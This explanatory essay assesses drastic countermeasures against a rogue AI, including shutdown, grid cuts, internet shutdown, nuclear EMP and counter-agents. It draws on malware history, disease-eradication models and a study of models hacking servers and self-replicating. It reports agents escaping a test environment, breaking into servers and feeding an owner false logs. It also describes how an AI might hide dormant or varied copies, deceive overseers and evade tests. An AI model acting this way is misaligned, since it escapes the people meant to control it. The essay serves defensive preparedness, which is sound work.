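# Criteria for judging drastic countermeasures to a rogue AI

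## The threat, the measures proposed and the six criteria

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control in ways that its developers and users did not intend. If one spread across many computers and endangered many lives, governments might consider drastic countermeasures, which are responses that would harm society as well as the AI. They could shut down data centres or power grids, disconnect the internet, set off a nuclear weapon at high altitude so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics, or release other software to hunt the AI down.

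Research on how to choose between them is sparse and recent. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, assesses three of the most extreme options. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a framework for matching responses to incidents. Gruetzemacher had earlier peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University, examines whether American officials could lawfully and quickly cut an AI's electricity.

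The question became less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Some specialists object to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that the test environment was badly secured. He may well be right about the cause, but an AI can be rogue without having a goal of its own. An agent that pursues an assigned goal by breaking into another company is already acting in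 a way that nobody intended.

### Rogue AI and loss of control

Vermeer defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend, and a rogue AI as the system responsible for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could be true of a model that has never left its data centre. Bengio and colleagues, in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), use a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues, in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), looked for a common definition in AI research and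 in other safety-critical industries and found none clear enough to act on.

Some of these definitions also cover cases in which a drastic countermeasure would make little sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios in which people passively cede control, and nobody would respond to those with a nuclear detonation. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In accidental loss of control, no system is working against people. For example, several agents may interact faster than anyone can supervise them, and disconnecting them from each other stops the problem. In adversarial loss of control, an AI intentionally undermines human control and adapts to people's responses. The most destructive proposals are mainly intended for an adversarial AI.

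Within that group, Vermeer considers only the worst incidents. He assumes that the rogue AI is, or soon will be, distributed around the world, and that someone has established that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the continuity of the American government. He suggests that such an AI might be deeply integrated with key systems, able to run without human maintainers, and directed at goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026, before the July break-in, that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They also report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

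Colgan and colleagues consider a much smaller emergency. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments while giving its owner false logs. They chose a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware because governments might ignore legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. The verdict on any measure depends heavily on the case chosen. A nuclear detonation would be an absurd response to an AI running in a single building, but cutting the power there would do little if the AI were also running in thousands of other places.

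### The measures

The mildest measure is shutdown, in which the developer takes the model out of service or the data-centre operator stops the machines it runs on. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would require companies that operate AI models to keep the ability to shut them down and to suspend risky accounts. The bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026. In Peter Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, describes a hardware version in which each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a regular signal from the authorities.

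Cutting grid power means that a utility, a grid operator or a government disconnects the electricity supply from outside. Officials might do this to a single facility if nobody inside can or will turn the machines off. Gruetzemacher considers the most extreme version, a widespread emergency shutdown of power infrastructure meant to deprive an AI of electricity wherever it runs.

An internet shutdown is meant to keep the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considers three methods: disrupting the systems that direct traffic between networks, disrupting the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the sites where networks meet.

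A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, or HEMP, comes from a nuclear warhead detonated high above the ground. The pulse induces sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below, which can disrupt or destroy computers, telecommunications and power equipment. A country would use it against a rogue AI to wreck the hardware the AI depends on. Vermeer takes the idea seriously mainly because few other measures would let a single country produce a worldwide effect so quickly.

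Counter-agents are programs, probably AIs themselves, that people would release against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two hypothetical kinds. "Digital vermin", a concept he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would spread from machine to machine and crowd out the rogue AI by using up the computing resources it needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would track the rogue AI through the systems it had reached and remove it.

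### Why switching the system off may not be enough

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked Oly Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut later wrote up the answer in *Can't we just unplug it?*, which lists six properties that make any system hard to shut down. The properties come in degrees, and enough of any one can make shutdown hard. Each leads fairly directly to a test for a countermeasure, though Sourbut does not derive these tests.

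Rapidity is the simplest. If a system gains power fast enough, people who are able to turn it off will still not do so in time. The first criterion is therefore how long a measure takes. Sourbut sees no real remedy for rapidity except anticipation and cautious building, though quicker shutdown mechanisms would help a little. Anticipation leads to a second criterion, whether a measure is prepared in advance, because equipment and legal authority that a government still has to arrange when the crisis begins will probably arrive too late.

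Imperceptibility makes the shortage of time worse, because people may not notice that a system is growing more powerful or heading in a harmful direction. It also gives an adversarial AI a chance to prepare. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* goes further, arguing that a smarter-than-human AI would have good reason to conceal its plans and could already have code running elsewhere by the time its operators noticed an escape attempt. Whether the AI can foresee a measure is therefore also a criterion. Another of Sourbut's properties, defence, supports this criterion, since a system may hold capabilities in reserve to resist being disabled. These need not be weapons. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order the shutdown.

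Robustness raises the question of whether a measure can eliminate every copy of the AI, meaning any running or stored instance from which it could resume activity. Software engineers work hard to avoid single points of failure, and anyone trying to stop a system without one must find every place it runs and then act on each. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the same point about today's strongest systems, which already run across many machines. Replication, which Sourbut lists separately under "expansionism", multiplies the places to search. Sourbut thought that AI systems of the time could not build this kind of robustness for themselves, but Colgan and colleagues now write that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device.

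Society's dependence on a system is a different kind of obstacle, because once hospitals or banks rely on it, removing it harms them. The decision has to take that harm into account. Sourbut adds that every lost service is valuable to somebody, who then has a reason to resist the shutdown. The same people would probably press to have the service restored soon afterwards, so it matters whether a government can undo a measure and when it can do so safely.

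Pulling the plug could still be useful locally. Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial" and that local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far. He called doing the same worldwide almost impossible.

### Containment, neutralisation and eradication

A measure can succeed in more than one sense. Containment stops the AI from spreading or acting freely, though copies may survive. Neutralisation removes the remaining threat so that authorities can lift containment safely. Eradication destroys every copy.

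The distinction between containment and neutralisation is central to Gruetzemacher's framework. If officials restore the networks and power while the AI can still resume, they return to roughly the same danger, and the shutdown has already done its damage. He treats neutralisation and eradication as nearly the same step, but one of his own examples shows why it helps to separate them. When agents have fallen into dangerous coordination by accident, disabling the mechanism that connects them may end the threat even though every agent survives. Neutralising an adversarial AI is closer to eradicating it, because a single dormant copy on ordinary consumer devices might be enough to restart it. One could leave the networks disconnected indefinitely, or replace the computing and network equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks this might be the safest path, but doubts that anyone would take it unless the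 incident had come close to an existential catastrophe.

The proposed measures have different aims. Vermeer says each form of internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its eradication by other means, without the internet. HEMP is meant to eradicate the AI or, failing that, severely limit what it can do. Counter-agents are harder to classify. Vermeer intends digital vermin to hinder the AI and hunter/killer AI to eradicate it. Gruetzemacher would save both mainly for neutralisation, since neither can immediately cut an AI off from the computing, networks and power it needs.

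### The six criteria

The six criteria for comparing measures come from the properties that make an AI hard to switch off and from the need to eventually lift containment.

- The chance of eliminating every copy is the probability that a measure leaves no running or stored instance from which the AI could resume. A measure may score badly here and still prevent a catastrophe by containing the AI for long enough.
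- Speed is the time a measure needs to take effect, including the time to detect the threat and decide, set against the time the AI needs to spread or do irreparable harm.
- Pre-positioning covers the equipment, legal powers, agreements and rehearsals that must exist before the crisis for the measure to work.
- Foreseeability is the extent to which the AI can learn of a measure or infer it in advance, and prepare so that it fails.
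- Collateral harm is the harm a measure does to people and society, whether or not it stops the AI.
- Reversibility is how fully and how soon people can undo the measure and repair its effects. It also depends on whether undoing the measure would let the AI resume.

Vermeer, Gruetzemacher, and Colgan and colleagues each use some of these criteria, but their starting points differ. Vermeer considers only measures that can reach the whole world and that the United States can carry out alone and at short notice. The first requirement excludes cutting power to data centres, as too local, and military strikes on power or computing infrastructure, which he judged hard to scale. He also leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He then lists what would have to be true for each remaining option to work. HEMP, for example, depends on four assumptions: the pulse does enough damage to ground-based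 electronics, enough suitable weapons exist, the attack hurts the AI more than it hurts humanity's ability to respond, and other nuclear powers do not retaliate.

This method is good at exposing weak assumptions, since a single implausible one can be enough to reject an option. However, the selection rules settle part of the comparison in advance by excluding anything that needs long negotiation during the crisis. Vermeer acknowledges that other options could become available if countries had coordinated beforehand. He also says that where authorities can identify specific targets, they might cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region instead of using HEMP. A measure that his rules exclude may therefore be preferable to one they allow.

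Gruetzemacher begins with the incident and sorts measures by severity, so that a more dangerous AI justifies more disruption. Collateral harm is the main criterion in this scheme. He brings in reversibility by contrasting automatic circuit-breakers, which are designed for quick reset, with deliberate escalation, which authorities maintain until they have verified that the threat is gone. He sets aside the problem of detecting and verifying an incident, although the speed of any response depends on it.

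Colgan and colleagues rank the measures and put disconnection from the grid last because it is the least precise and the costliest. For each measure, they name who would have to act and why the action might fail, so they focus more on legal powers and practical preparation than on physics. They limit the study to American domestic authority and to agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. If an agent can move to other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, they write, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

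## How likely a measure is to eliminate every copy

Destroying nearly all of an AI's copies is far easier than destroying all of them. Suppose that there are N copies and that each survives a measure with the same probability q, whatever happens to the others. The measure then destroys any one copy with probability 1 − q, and it destroys all of them with probability

(1 − q)^N.

With 10,000 copies and a q of 0.001, the measure destroys 99.9 percent of copies on average, leaving ten. The chance that it destroys all 10,000 is only about 0.0045 percent, or roughly 1 in 22,000. For an even chance of destroying them all, the measure could miss no more than about one copy in 14,000, and for a 95 percent chance, no more than one in 195,000. Doubling the number of copies squares the probability of success, so the chance falls sharply if the AI is still copying itself while officials decide what to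 do.

### Shared weaknesses and shared protections

The formula assumes that the copies' fates are independent, which is unlikely. Copies of the same program running on similar machines share weaknesses. If people find a flaw that lets them remove the AI from one machine, the same flaw will probably let them remove it from thousands. In the extreme case, there is a 99.9 percent chance that the method works everywhere and a 0.1 percent chance that it works nowhere. Each copy still survives with probability 0.001, but the chance of destroying all 10,000 is now 99.9 percent.

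Shared protections can have the opposite effect. Suppose ten of the 10,000 copies sit in one facility that the measure cannot affect, and the measure is certain to destroy the rest. The average survival probability is again 0.001, but the chance of eliminating every copy is zero.

An average success rate isn't enough to work out the chance of eliminating every copy. It's more useful to ask whether one method works against all the copies, and how well the measure performs where it performs worst. An adversarial AI that understood this would have a reason to vary its copies and put a few of them somewhere unusual.

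### Whether every copy has to go

Public-health workers can end an epidemic without finding every infected person. What matters is the effective reproductive number, which is the average number of new cases that one infected person causes when part of the population has some protection. *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a paper on eliminating infectious diseases, gives it as

R_E = R_0 (1 − p),

where R_0 is the number of new cases that one person would cause if nobody had protection, and p is the protected share of the population. If R_E stays below one, each generation of cases tends to be smaller than the last, and the disease eventually dies out. The further below one it is, the faster this happens. Elimination takes twice as long at 0.75 as at 0.5, other things being equal.

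The same could be true of a self-copying AI. If each copy would normally make two more before somebody removed it, blocking more than half of those attempts would make the population shrink. This might be enough against what Gruetzemacher calls a swarm, many fairly unsophisticated agents spread across cloud services and consumer devices. He thinks a swarm would be hard to eradicate because its agents are so numerous and can replicate and adapt. But authorities wouldn't need to find all of them at once if they could keep removing them faster than they spread.

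However, the argument only works if the existing copies also disappear. An infection ends even without treatment because the infected person recovers or dies, but a stored copy of an AI can sit on a disk for years. While dormant, it adds nothing to the reproductive number, but it can begin copying itself again if someone or something starts it up. Stopping replication is therefore a good way to get rid of active copies on machines that people regularly clean or replace, but it doesn't remove dormant ones. If an AI has prepared dormant copies, authorities still have to eliminate every copy or keep their restrictions in place.

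### What disease eradication suggests

Public health has careful definitions for different degrees of success. Dowdle (1998), in *The principles of disease elimination and eradication*, reported the ones that an international workshop had discussed the year before:

- Control reduces a disease to a level that people in the area find acceptable, and they have to continue their efforts to keep it there.
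- Elimination reduces new cases or infections to zero in a defined area, but people still have to stop the disease from re-establishing itself.
- Eradication permanently reduces new infections to zero worldwide, so people can stop their control measures.
- Extinction means that the infectious agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory.

Containing an AI resembles controlling a disease, because both last only as long as the effort does. Elimination would correspond to one country clearing the AI from its own networks. *How absolute is zero?*, a history of the definitions of malaria elimination, quotes a 1982 conference report acknowledging that infection arriving from elsewhere can reverse elimination. An AI could return from abroad much faster than malaria, unless the country also stayed disconnected. The CDC, the American public-health agency, published a working group's proposal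 to replace the word "elimination" with "regional eradication". Even under the group's definition, people could stop control measures only once there was no further risk of importing the disease.

The word "eradication" may also cause confusion. Eradicating an AI corresponds to "extinction" in Dowdle's list. His "eradication" is closer to neutralisation, since it means people can safely stop their control measures. Smallpox is his example of eradication, and he had no example of extinction, because laboratories still held the smallpox virus. People accept the risk of keeping the virus because very few laboratories have it and they guard it closely. A developer might similarly want to keep one secured copy of a rogue AI to study what went wrong. That could reasonably count as success if the security were good enough, even though the chance of eliminating every copy would be zero.

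Dowdle also lists three main indicators of whether people can eradicate a disease. They need an intervention that interrupts transmission. They need tests sensitive enough to detect any infection that could spread, and simple enough for laboratories around the world to use. The pathogen must also need humans to complete its life cycle, with no other animal host and no ability to multiply in the environment. In 1993 an international task force assessed more than 80 infectious diseases and judged six eradicable.

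A widely distributed AI would do badly on all three. Nobody has shown that any of the proposed interventions works or has a reliable test for dormant copies, and backup disks could serve as the equivalent of an animal reservoir. Dowdle says that a reservoir does not rule out eradication if people can target it effectively, and that a disease can become eradicable when research produces better tools. Better tools could also make it possible to eliminate a rogue AI, but they would have to exist before the crisis.

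### High-altitude electromagnetic pulse

HEMP is the only measure on the list that destroys hardware over a large area, so it might seem the most likely to eliminate every copy. The pulse has three parts. E1, which is very fast and intense, is the part that threatens electronics. E2 resembles lightning. E3 is slower and weaker and mainly affects long power lines and connected transformers. Vermeer considers a strategy that relies on E1 alone.

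At its strongest, E1 reaches about 50,000 volts per metre at ground level. This induces about 500 volts in a piece of metal one centimetre long, which could permanently damage small components. Longer wires pick up more energy, so a device on a long cable is in more danger. A more powerful warhead does not help much, since the peak field levels off at around 50,000 volts per metre above a certain weapon size.

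But many of the AI's machines would be indoors. According to Vermeer, a building with metal siding and no windows reduces the field tenfold, to at most about 5,000 volts per metre. Masonry and concrete reduce it less, but still significantly. Many devices also have some built-in protection against static electricity. The effect depends too on which way the wires run and whether the device is on. Vermeer concludes that the damage probably can't be known without an actual detonation. He suspects that large computing facilities, the obvious targets, would be among the better-shielded buildings.

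Coverage is the other problem. A single detonation could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would receive less than half of the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres would receive more than three-quarters of it. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it with a strong field would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

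Covering the whole area would take ten times as many detonations. Vermeer offers the figure of 150 as an extreme illustration, and the number would be lower if a weaker field were enough or if people knew where to aim. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the part of the atmosphere that produces the pulse, and nobody knows how long it takes to recover. The untouched nine-tenths of the area is a bigger obstacle to elimination than the number of weapons, because the AI needs only one machine there to survive.

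The best evidence on what a pulse does to real equipment comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation supported by electric utilities. EPRI (2019) spent three years studying how HEMP affects the American transmission system, which carries electricity over long distances. It tested digital protective relays, the small computers that disconnect a power line when something goes wrong. Some relays were exposed directly to simulated pulses. In other tests, researchers sent surges into the relays to imitate what the cables would pick up, then compared the results with a model of the grid.

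EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that a moderately powerful pulse could disrupt or damage about 5 percent of the relays at the ends of transmission lines across one of the large regional grids, and that a more severe pulse could affect about 15 percent. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, gives the field strengths behind these estimates as 25,000 volts per metre for the moderate pulse and 50,000 for the severe one. The higher figure is the same peak that Vermeer used, but Horton adds that the field is this strong only at the worst location on the ground.

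The tests also support what Vermeer says about buildings and cables. Relays withstood direct exposure better than the researchers expected, but surges arriving along cables damaged them at lower voltages than expected. A control building with metal on all six sides protected the relays adequately. T&D World, a trade magazine for the power industry, reports that protections such as shielded cables, surge protectors and better grounding worked even at 50,000 volts per metre. If one operator installs these throughout its facilities, all the equipment there is likely to survive together, which would defeat an attempt to eliminate every copy.

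EPRI's percentages don't directly confirm or refute Vermeer's estimate of the strong-field area. They are averages over a whole regional grid, including places with a fairly weak field, and EPRI modelled a burst that spread a pulse over about three million square miles. The percentages are also for relays, not servers. EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*, an update from November 2020, still lists tests of equipment that consumes electricity, such as servers, as future work. A server might be more fragile than a relay, or better protected by the building around it.

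Some military specialists think EPRI was far too optimistic. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), a critique by a task force of military, government and industry experts, says that EPRI's assumed burst height reduced the peak field by about 65 percent. It also says that a commission set up by Congress had seen relays malfunction at surges of 3,000 to 5,000 volts, while EPRI's did so at 15,000 to 80,000. EPRI studied only one detonation and left out power plants and local distribution. These objections are serious, and the assumed burst height is particularly doubtful here because a government trying to destroy an AI would presumably want the strongest pulse it could get.

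This disagreement matters much more for the safety of the grid than for the chance of eliminating an AI. Suppose the critics are right and the true damage is five times EPRI's higher figure, so that 75 percent of machines fail. If the AI had only 100 copies, each on a machine that failed independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them would still be less than one in a trillion. Some of the machines counted as failures would also need only a restart.

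HEMP could also stop the AI by cutting off its electricity. Vermeer thinks it might disrupt the power grid even where it doesn't destroy computers, and EPRI found that a blackout across several states was possible. But a blackout doesn't erase disks, and sites with their own generators could keep running for a while. On this evidence, HEMP might severely limit the AI but is very unlikely to eliminate every copy.

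### Internet shutdown

The number of connections alone makes a complete internet shutdown very difficult. Vermeer cites two counts of internet exchange points, the sites where networks meet. One database lists more than 1,000 with more than one connected network, and another count is more than 1,500. Submarine cables carry almost all traffic between continents, and more than 600 were active or planned as of early 2025. Large companies have private links that bypass the public exchange points, and satellites would keep working even if somebody disabled every cable. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet fast enough to be useful against a rogue AI.

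A measure could disrupt a large share of traffic without reaching every site, because a few exchange points handle much more than the rest. Similarly, Gruetzemacher suggests that a partial shutdown might help with containment, though he expects that the AI could still spread.

An AI that had stored numerical addresses could continue without the directory of website names, because software needs names much less than people do. The directory is also widely duplicated. Twelve organisations run the 13 servers at the top of it, but those servers have nearly 2,000 instances around the world, and many other machines keep local copies of the information. If the largest networks stopped carrying traffic, an AI might also find new routes through smaller ones.

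Even if a government overcame all of this and cut every connection, each copy would still be on its machine, and many would still be running. This is why Vermeer expects a shutdown only to contain the AI. In the formula, q remains close to one however well the shutdown works.

A shutdown could make elimination harder. People normally use a network to search computers for malicious software and to send out updates and removal tools. After a shutdown, somebody would have to visit the machines or reconnect them in small groups. Vermeer's suggested order takes account of this, at least implicitly. He would release counter-agents against the AI first and then use shutdown measures to limit what remained. If authorities instead used counter-agents after containment, as Gruetzemacher prefers, they would have to leave some networks running or restore part of the internet while the AI might still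 be on it.

### Counter-agents

Counter-agents are the only measure designed to find individual copies. A hunter/killer AI would have to get into every affected system, stay there, recognise the rogue AI in whatever form it had taken, remove it, and prevent its return. Vermeer lists three minimum requirements: the ability to break into new systems and keep running there, the ability to defeat an adaptive opponent, and continued human control. He is unsure whether the last two are compatible, since a hunter with strict limits on its behaviour might lose to an opponent without them.

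A process made up of several fairly reliable steps can still be unreliable. If the hunter reaches 99 percent of the affected machines, recognises the AI on 99 percent of those, and removes it 99 percent of the time, it clears about 97 percent. Out of 10,000 copies, about 300 would survive. The hunter could not reach machines that are switched off or disconnected.

Digital vermin have the easier task of competing with the rogue AI for processors, but they do not help eliminate every copy, because a stored copy needs no processor time. Vermeer also assumes that the rogue AI has not already made the machines it controls resistant to vermin, which seems optimistic if the AI is good at breaking into computers.

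The rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices, whereas counter-agents could have whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this might compensate for the limits on their behaviour. If the counter-agents found a feature common to every copy, they could also benefit from the same kind of shared weakness that raised the figure above from 0.0045 percent to 99.9 percent. Vermeer rates counter-agents as more likely to be effective than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. That ranking seems right for elimination in particular, mainly because the other two options are so poor.

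### How complete past malware removals were

People have tried before to remove self-spreading, non-AI software from the whole internet. Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared in November 2008 and spread to millions of machines, even though Microsoft had released a fix about a month earlier for the flaw it used. The worm regularly contacted a changing list of internet addresses to look for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers contained it by taking control of those addresses so that its makers could not send any, and the makers eventually abandoned the worm.

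But it did not remove Conficker from people's computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, and that national cleanup campaigns had no visible effect on the rate of removal. The worm persisted because owners did not know their machines were infected or had no reason to care, even though it was not fighting back during those years.

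The removal of Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to distribute other malicious software, was more thorough. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled it. German police then used those servers to send the infected computers a program that removed Emotet in April. Nearly every infected machine accepted updates from the servers, so the police did not have to find each machine separately.

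Emotet was nevertheless active again in November 2021. Researchers saw TrickBot, another piece of malware, installing new Emotet software on computers it had already infected. The police had done well at clearing the infected machines, but people still had the code and another way to distribute it. Similarly, if a criminal group or a foreign government had a rogue AI's stored parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), it could run the AI again even after every computer the AI had broken into was cleared.

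A rogue AI would differ from malware such as Conficker in ways that help each side. Conficker became mostly harmless once its makers could not reach it, because it depended on them for instructions. A rogue AI could choose its own next steps, so a million forgotten copies of it would be much more dangerous than a million of Conficker. It could also rewrite the software around it to avoid recognition, and it would be unlikely to accept a removal program from the police. But the most capable models are very large files that need specialised and expensive hardware to run well, so they could operate at full speed in far fewer places, where unusual activity would be easier to notice. An AI could divide its parameters among many ordinary devices, but Gruetzemacher expects that it would then run very slowly. A model's size therefore helps searchers find running copies, but it is less help in finding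 copies that are only stored.

### Proving that no copy remains

Even if a measure destroyed every copy, people would have trouble confirming it. Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that some copies survived, and a search that would find surviving copies 90 percent of the time finds nothing. The probability that copies remain falls to about 9 percent. But if the AI hides so well that the search would find it only 10 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 47 percent. Repeating the search may not help, because a hiding place that defeats it once will probably defeat it again.

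Gruetzemacher expects an AI in this position to stay hidden. If it did, people would see no sign of it whether it was gone or waiting, and he warns that restoring the disabled infrastructure could be very tempting.

The number of places to search is a problem even without deliberate hiding. If inspectors examine a million randomly chosen devices perfectly and find no copies, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three devices in a million contain one. Among ten billion devices, that could still leave as many as 30,000 copies. Random inspection can therefore show that an AI has become rare, but inspectors would have to examine nearly every device to show that it is gone.

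Existing detection methods were not designed to find every copy of a rogue AI. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* says that they depend on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with little independent evaluation. Models may also behave differently during tests. If anyone can download and modify a model, there may be nobody monitoring a given version. These methods provide no equivalent of Dowdle's sensitive and simple test, which laboratories everywhere could use to look for the last infections.

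Officials would also be under pressure to declare success early. *Quantitative analyses and modelling to support achievement of the 2020 goals*, a study of nine neglected tropical diseases, reports that because the goal of elimination attracts political support, public health organisations began to use the word for what was formally only control. For leprosy, the target was fewer than one case per 10,000 people. The study warns that if officials relax their efforts after reaching such a target, progress stalls at best, and at worst the disease comes back. With an adversarial AI, a low count could be even weaker evidence of success, since it would tend to leave out the copies that were hardest to find.

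Replacing the equipment would remove much of the need to search for copies, and Gruetzemacher thinks it would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone. But people would want their old files back, and those could include a copy of the AI.

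## How fast a measure must act

The chance of eliminating every copy depends on how many copies exist when a measure takes effect, and a self-copying AI keeps adding to them while people work out what to do. The delay has five stages:

- Detection lasts until somebody notices that something is wrong.
- Diagnosis lasts until investigators know that an AI is responsible, which one it is and roughly where it is running.
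- Decision lasts until someone with the authority to act has chosen a measure and ordered it. This includes any time that officials spend establishing their legal powers.
- Execution is the time that people or machines need to carry out the order.
- Taking effect is the time between carrying out the order and actually hindering the AI.

Suppose that an AI has 10 copies when it escapes and that the number doubles every six hours. After a total delay of t hours, the number of copies is

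N = 10 × 2^(t/6).

Suppose also that the eventual measure has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others. The survival formula then gives the chance of destroying them all.

| Total delay | Copies | Chance of eliminating every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 11 | 99 percent |
| 24 hours | 160 | 85 percent |
| 48 hours | 2,560 | 8 percent |
| 72 hours | about 41,000 | effectively zero |

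Most of the chance of success disappears during the second day. Even if the measure missed one copy in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, officials could take only about 20 hours longer for the same chance, because the number of copies grows tenfold in that time.

A fast measure is also of little use if an earlier stage is slow. Suppose that detection, diagnosis and decision take 66 of the 72 hours, and the measure takes the other six to execute and take effect. Even if the measure worked instantly, there would still be about 20,000 copies to destroy, and the chance of destroying them all would be less than one in 500 million. Cutting the first three stages to 18 hours would bring the chance back to 85 percent, even if the measure still took six hours.

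The six-hour doubling time is only an assumption, and no AI could keep doubling forever, since it would run out of suitable machines. Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without human help, show how fast copying can be in practice.

### How fast computer worms spread

The Slammer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer was faster partly because the whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply.

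Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few essential services needed. This was quick by human standards, but Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could, so the blocking reduced congestion without limiting the spread. The researchers thought that if the worm had stopped sending after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

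Several of the same researchers had already studied how quickly an automatic defence would need to work. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues defined its reaction time as the time needed to detect the worm, inform every participating network and activate the defence. They included no time for a decision because the system would act by itself. They simulated a worm like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable machines and counted a defence as completely effective if it was 95 percent certain to limit infections to 1 percent of those machines after 24 hours.

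How quickly the defence had to react depended on what it blocked. It had to react within 20 minutes if it blocked all traffic from machines known to be infected, but had two hours if it blocked any traffic containing a recognisable piece of the worm. The second method allows more time because one infection gives defenders enough information to block all later ones, whereas the first requires them to identify every newly infected machine.

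People fighting a rogue AI would face a similar choice between isolating machines one by one and finding a feature that all its copies share. The second would again give them more time, unless the AI kept rewriting itself to remove that feature.

Faster worms leave much less time to react. To confine a worm ten times as fast as Code Red to 10 percent of vulnerable machines, a defence that blocks infected machines would have to react within three minutes, and one that recognises the worm's contents within 18 minutes. For a worm a hundred times as fast as Code Red, roughly the speed of Slammer, even a defence that recognises the worm's contents would have to react within two minutes.

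These limits assume that every network takes part. When the researchers assumed that only the 100 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic, no reaction was fast enough to keep infections by the worm ten times as fast below 18 percent, because enough got through on the few unprotected routes. A partial internet shutdown might fail for the same reason, however fast it was.

"Internet Quarantine" treated containing a computer worm as a way to buy time for repairs, and assumed that highly motivated specialists would need at least 24 hours to develop and distribute a fix. Most owners took much longer to repair their machines. In the Code Red outbreak, they took 16 days to fix the flaw that the worm used on most of the infected machines.

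### How fast an AI could copy itself

An AI would probably spread more slowly than the Slammer worm, because it is hundreds of millions of times larger and needs powerful hardware. The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. The researchers instructed AI models to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

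The success rate rose quickly from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent of runs. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen, a model that anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves, because they have no access to their own parameters. Several versions of Qwen copied themselves, and one that runs on a single graphics processor succeeded in 33 percent of runs.

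The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one prompt to a Qwen model on a machine in Canada and did not intervene again. The model broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each.

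The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a simulator that Palisade built from the times and success rates it had measured. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours with an unlimited supply of targets. If it started with one copy, the number doubled about every 53 minutes, nearly seven times as fast as in the worked example. Palisade presents this as an upper limit.

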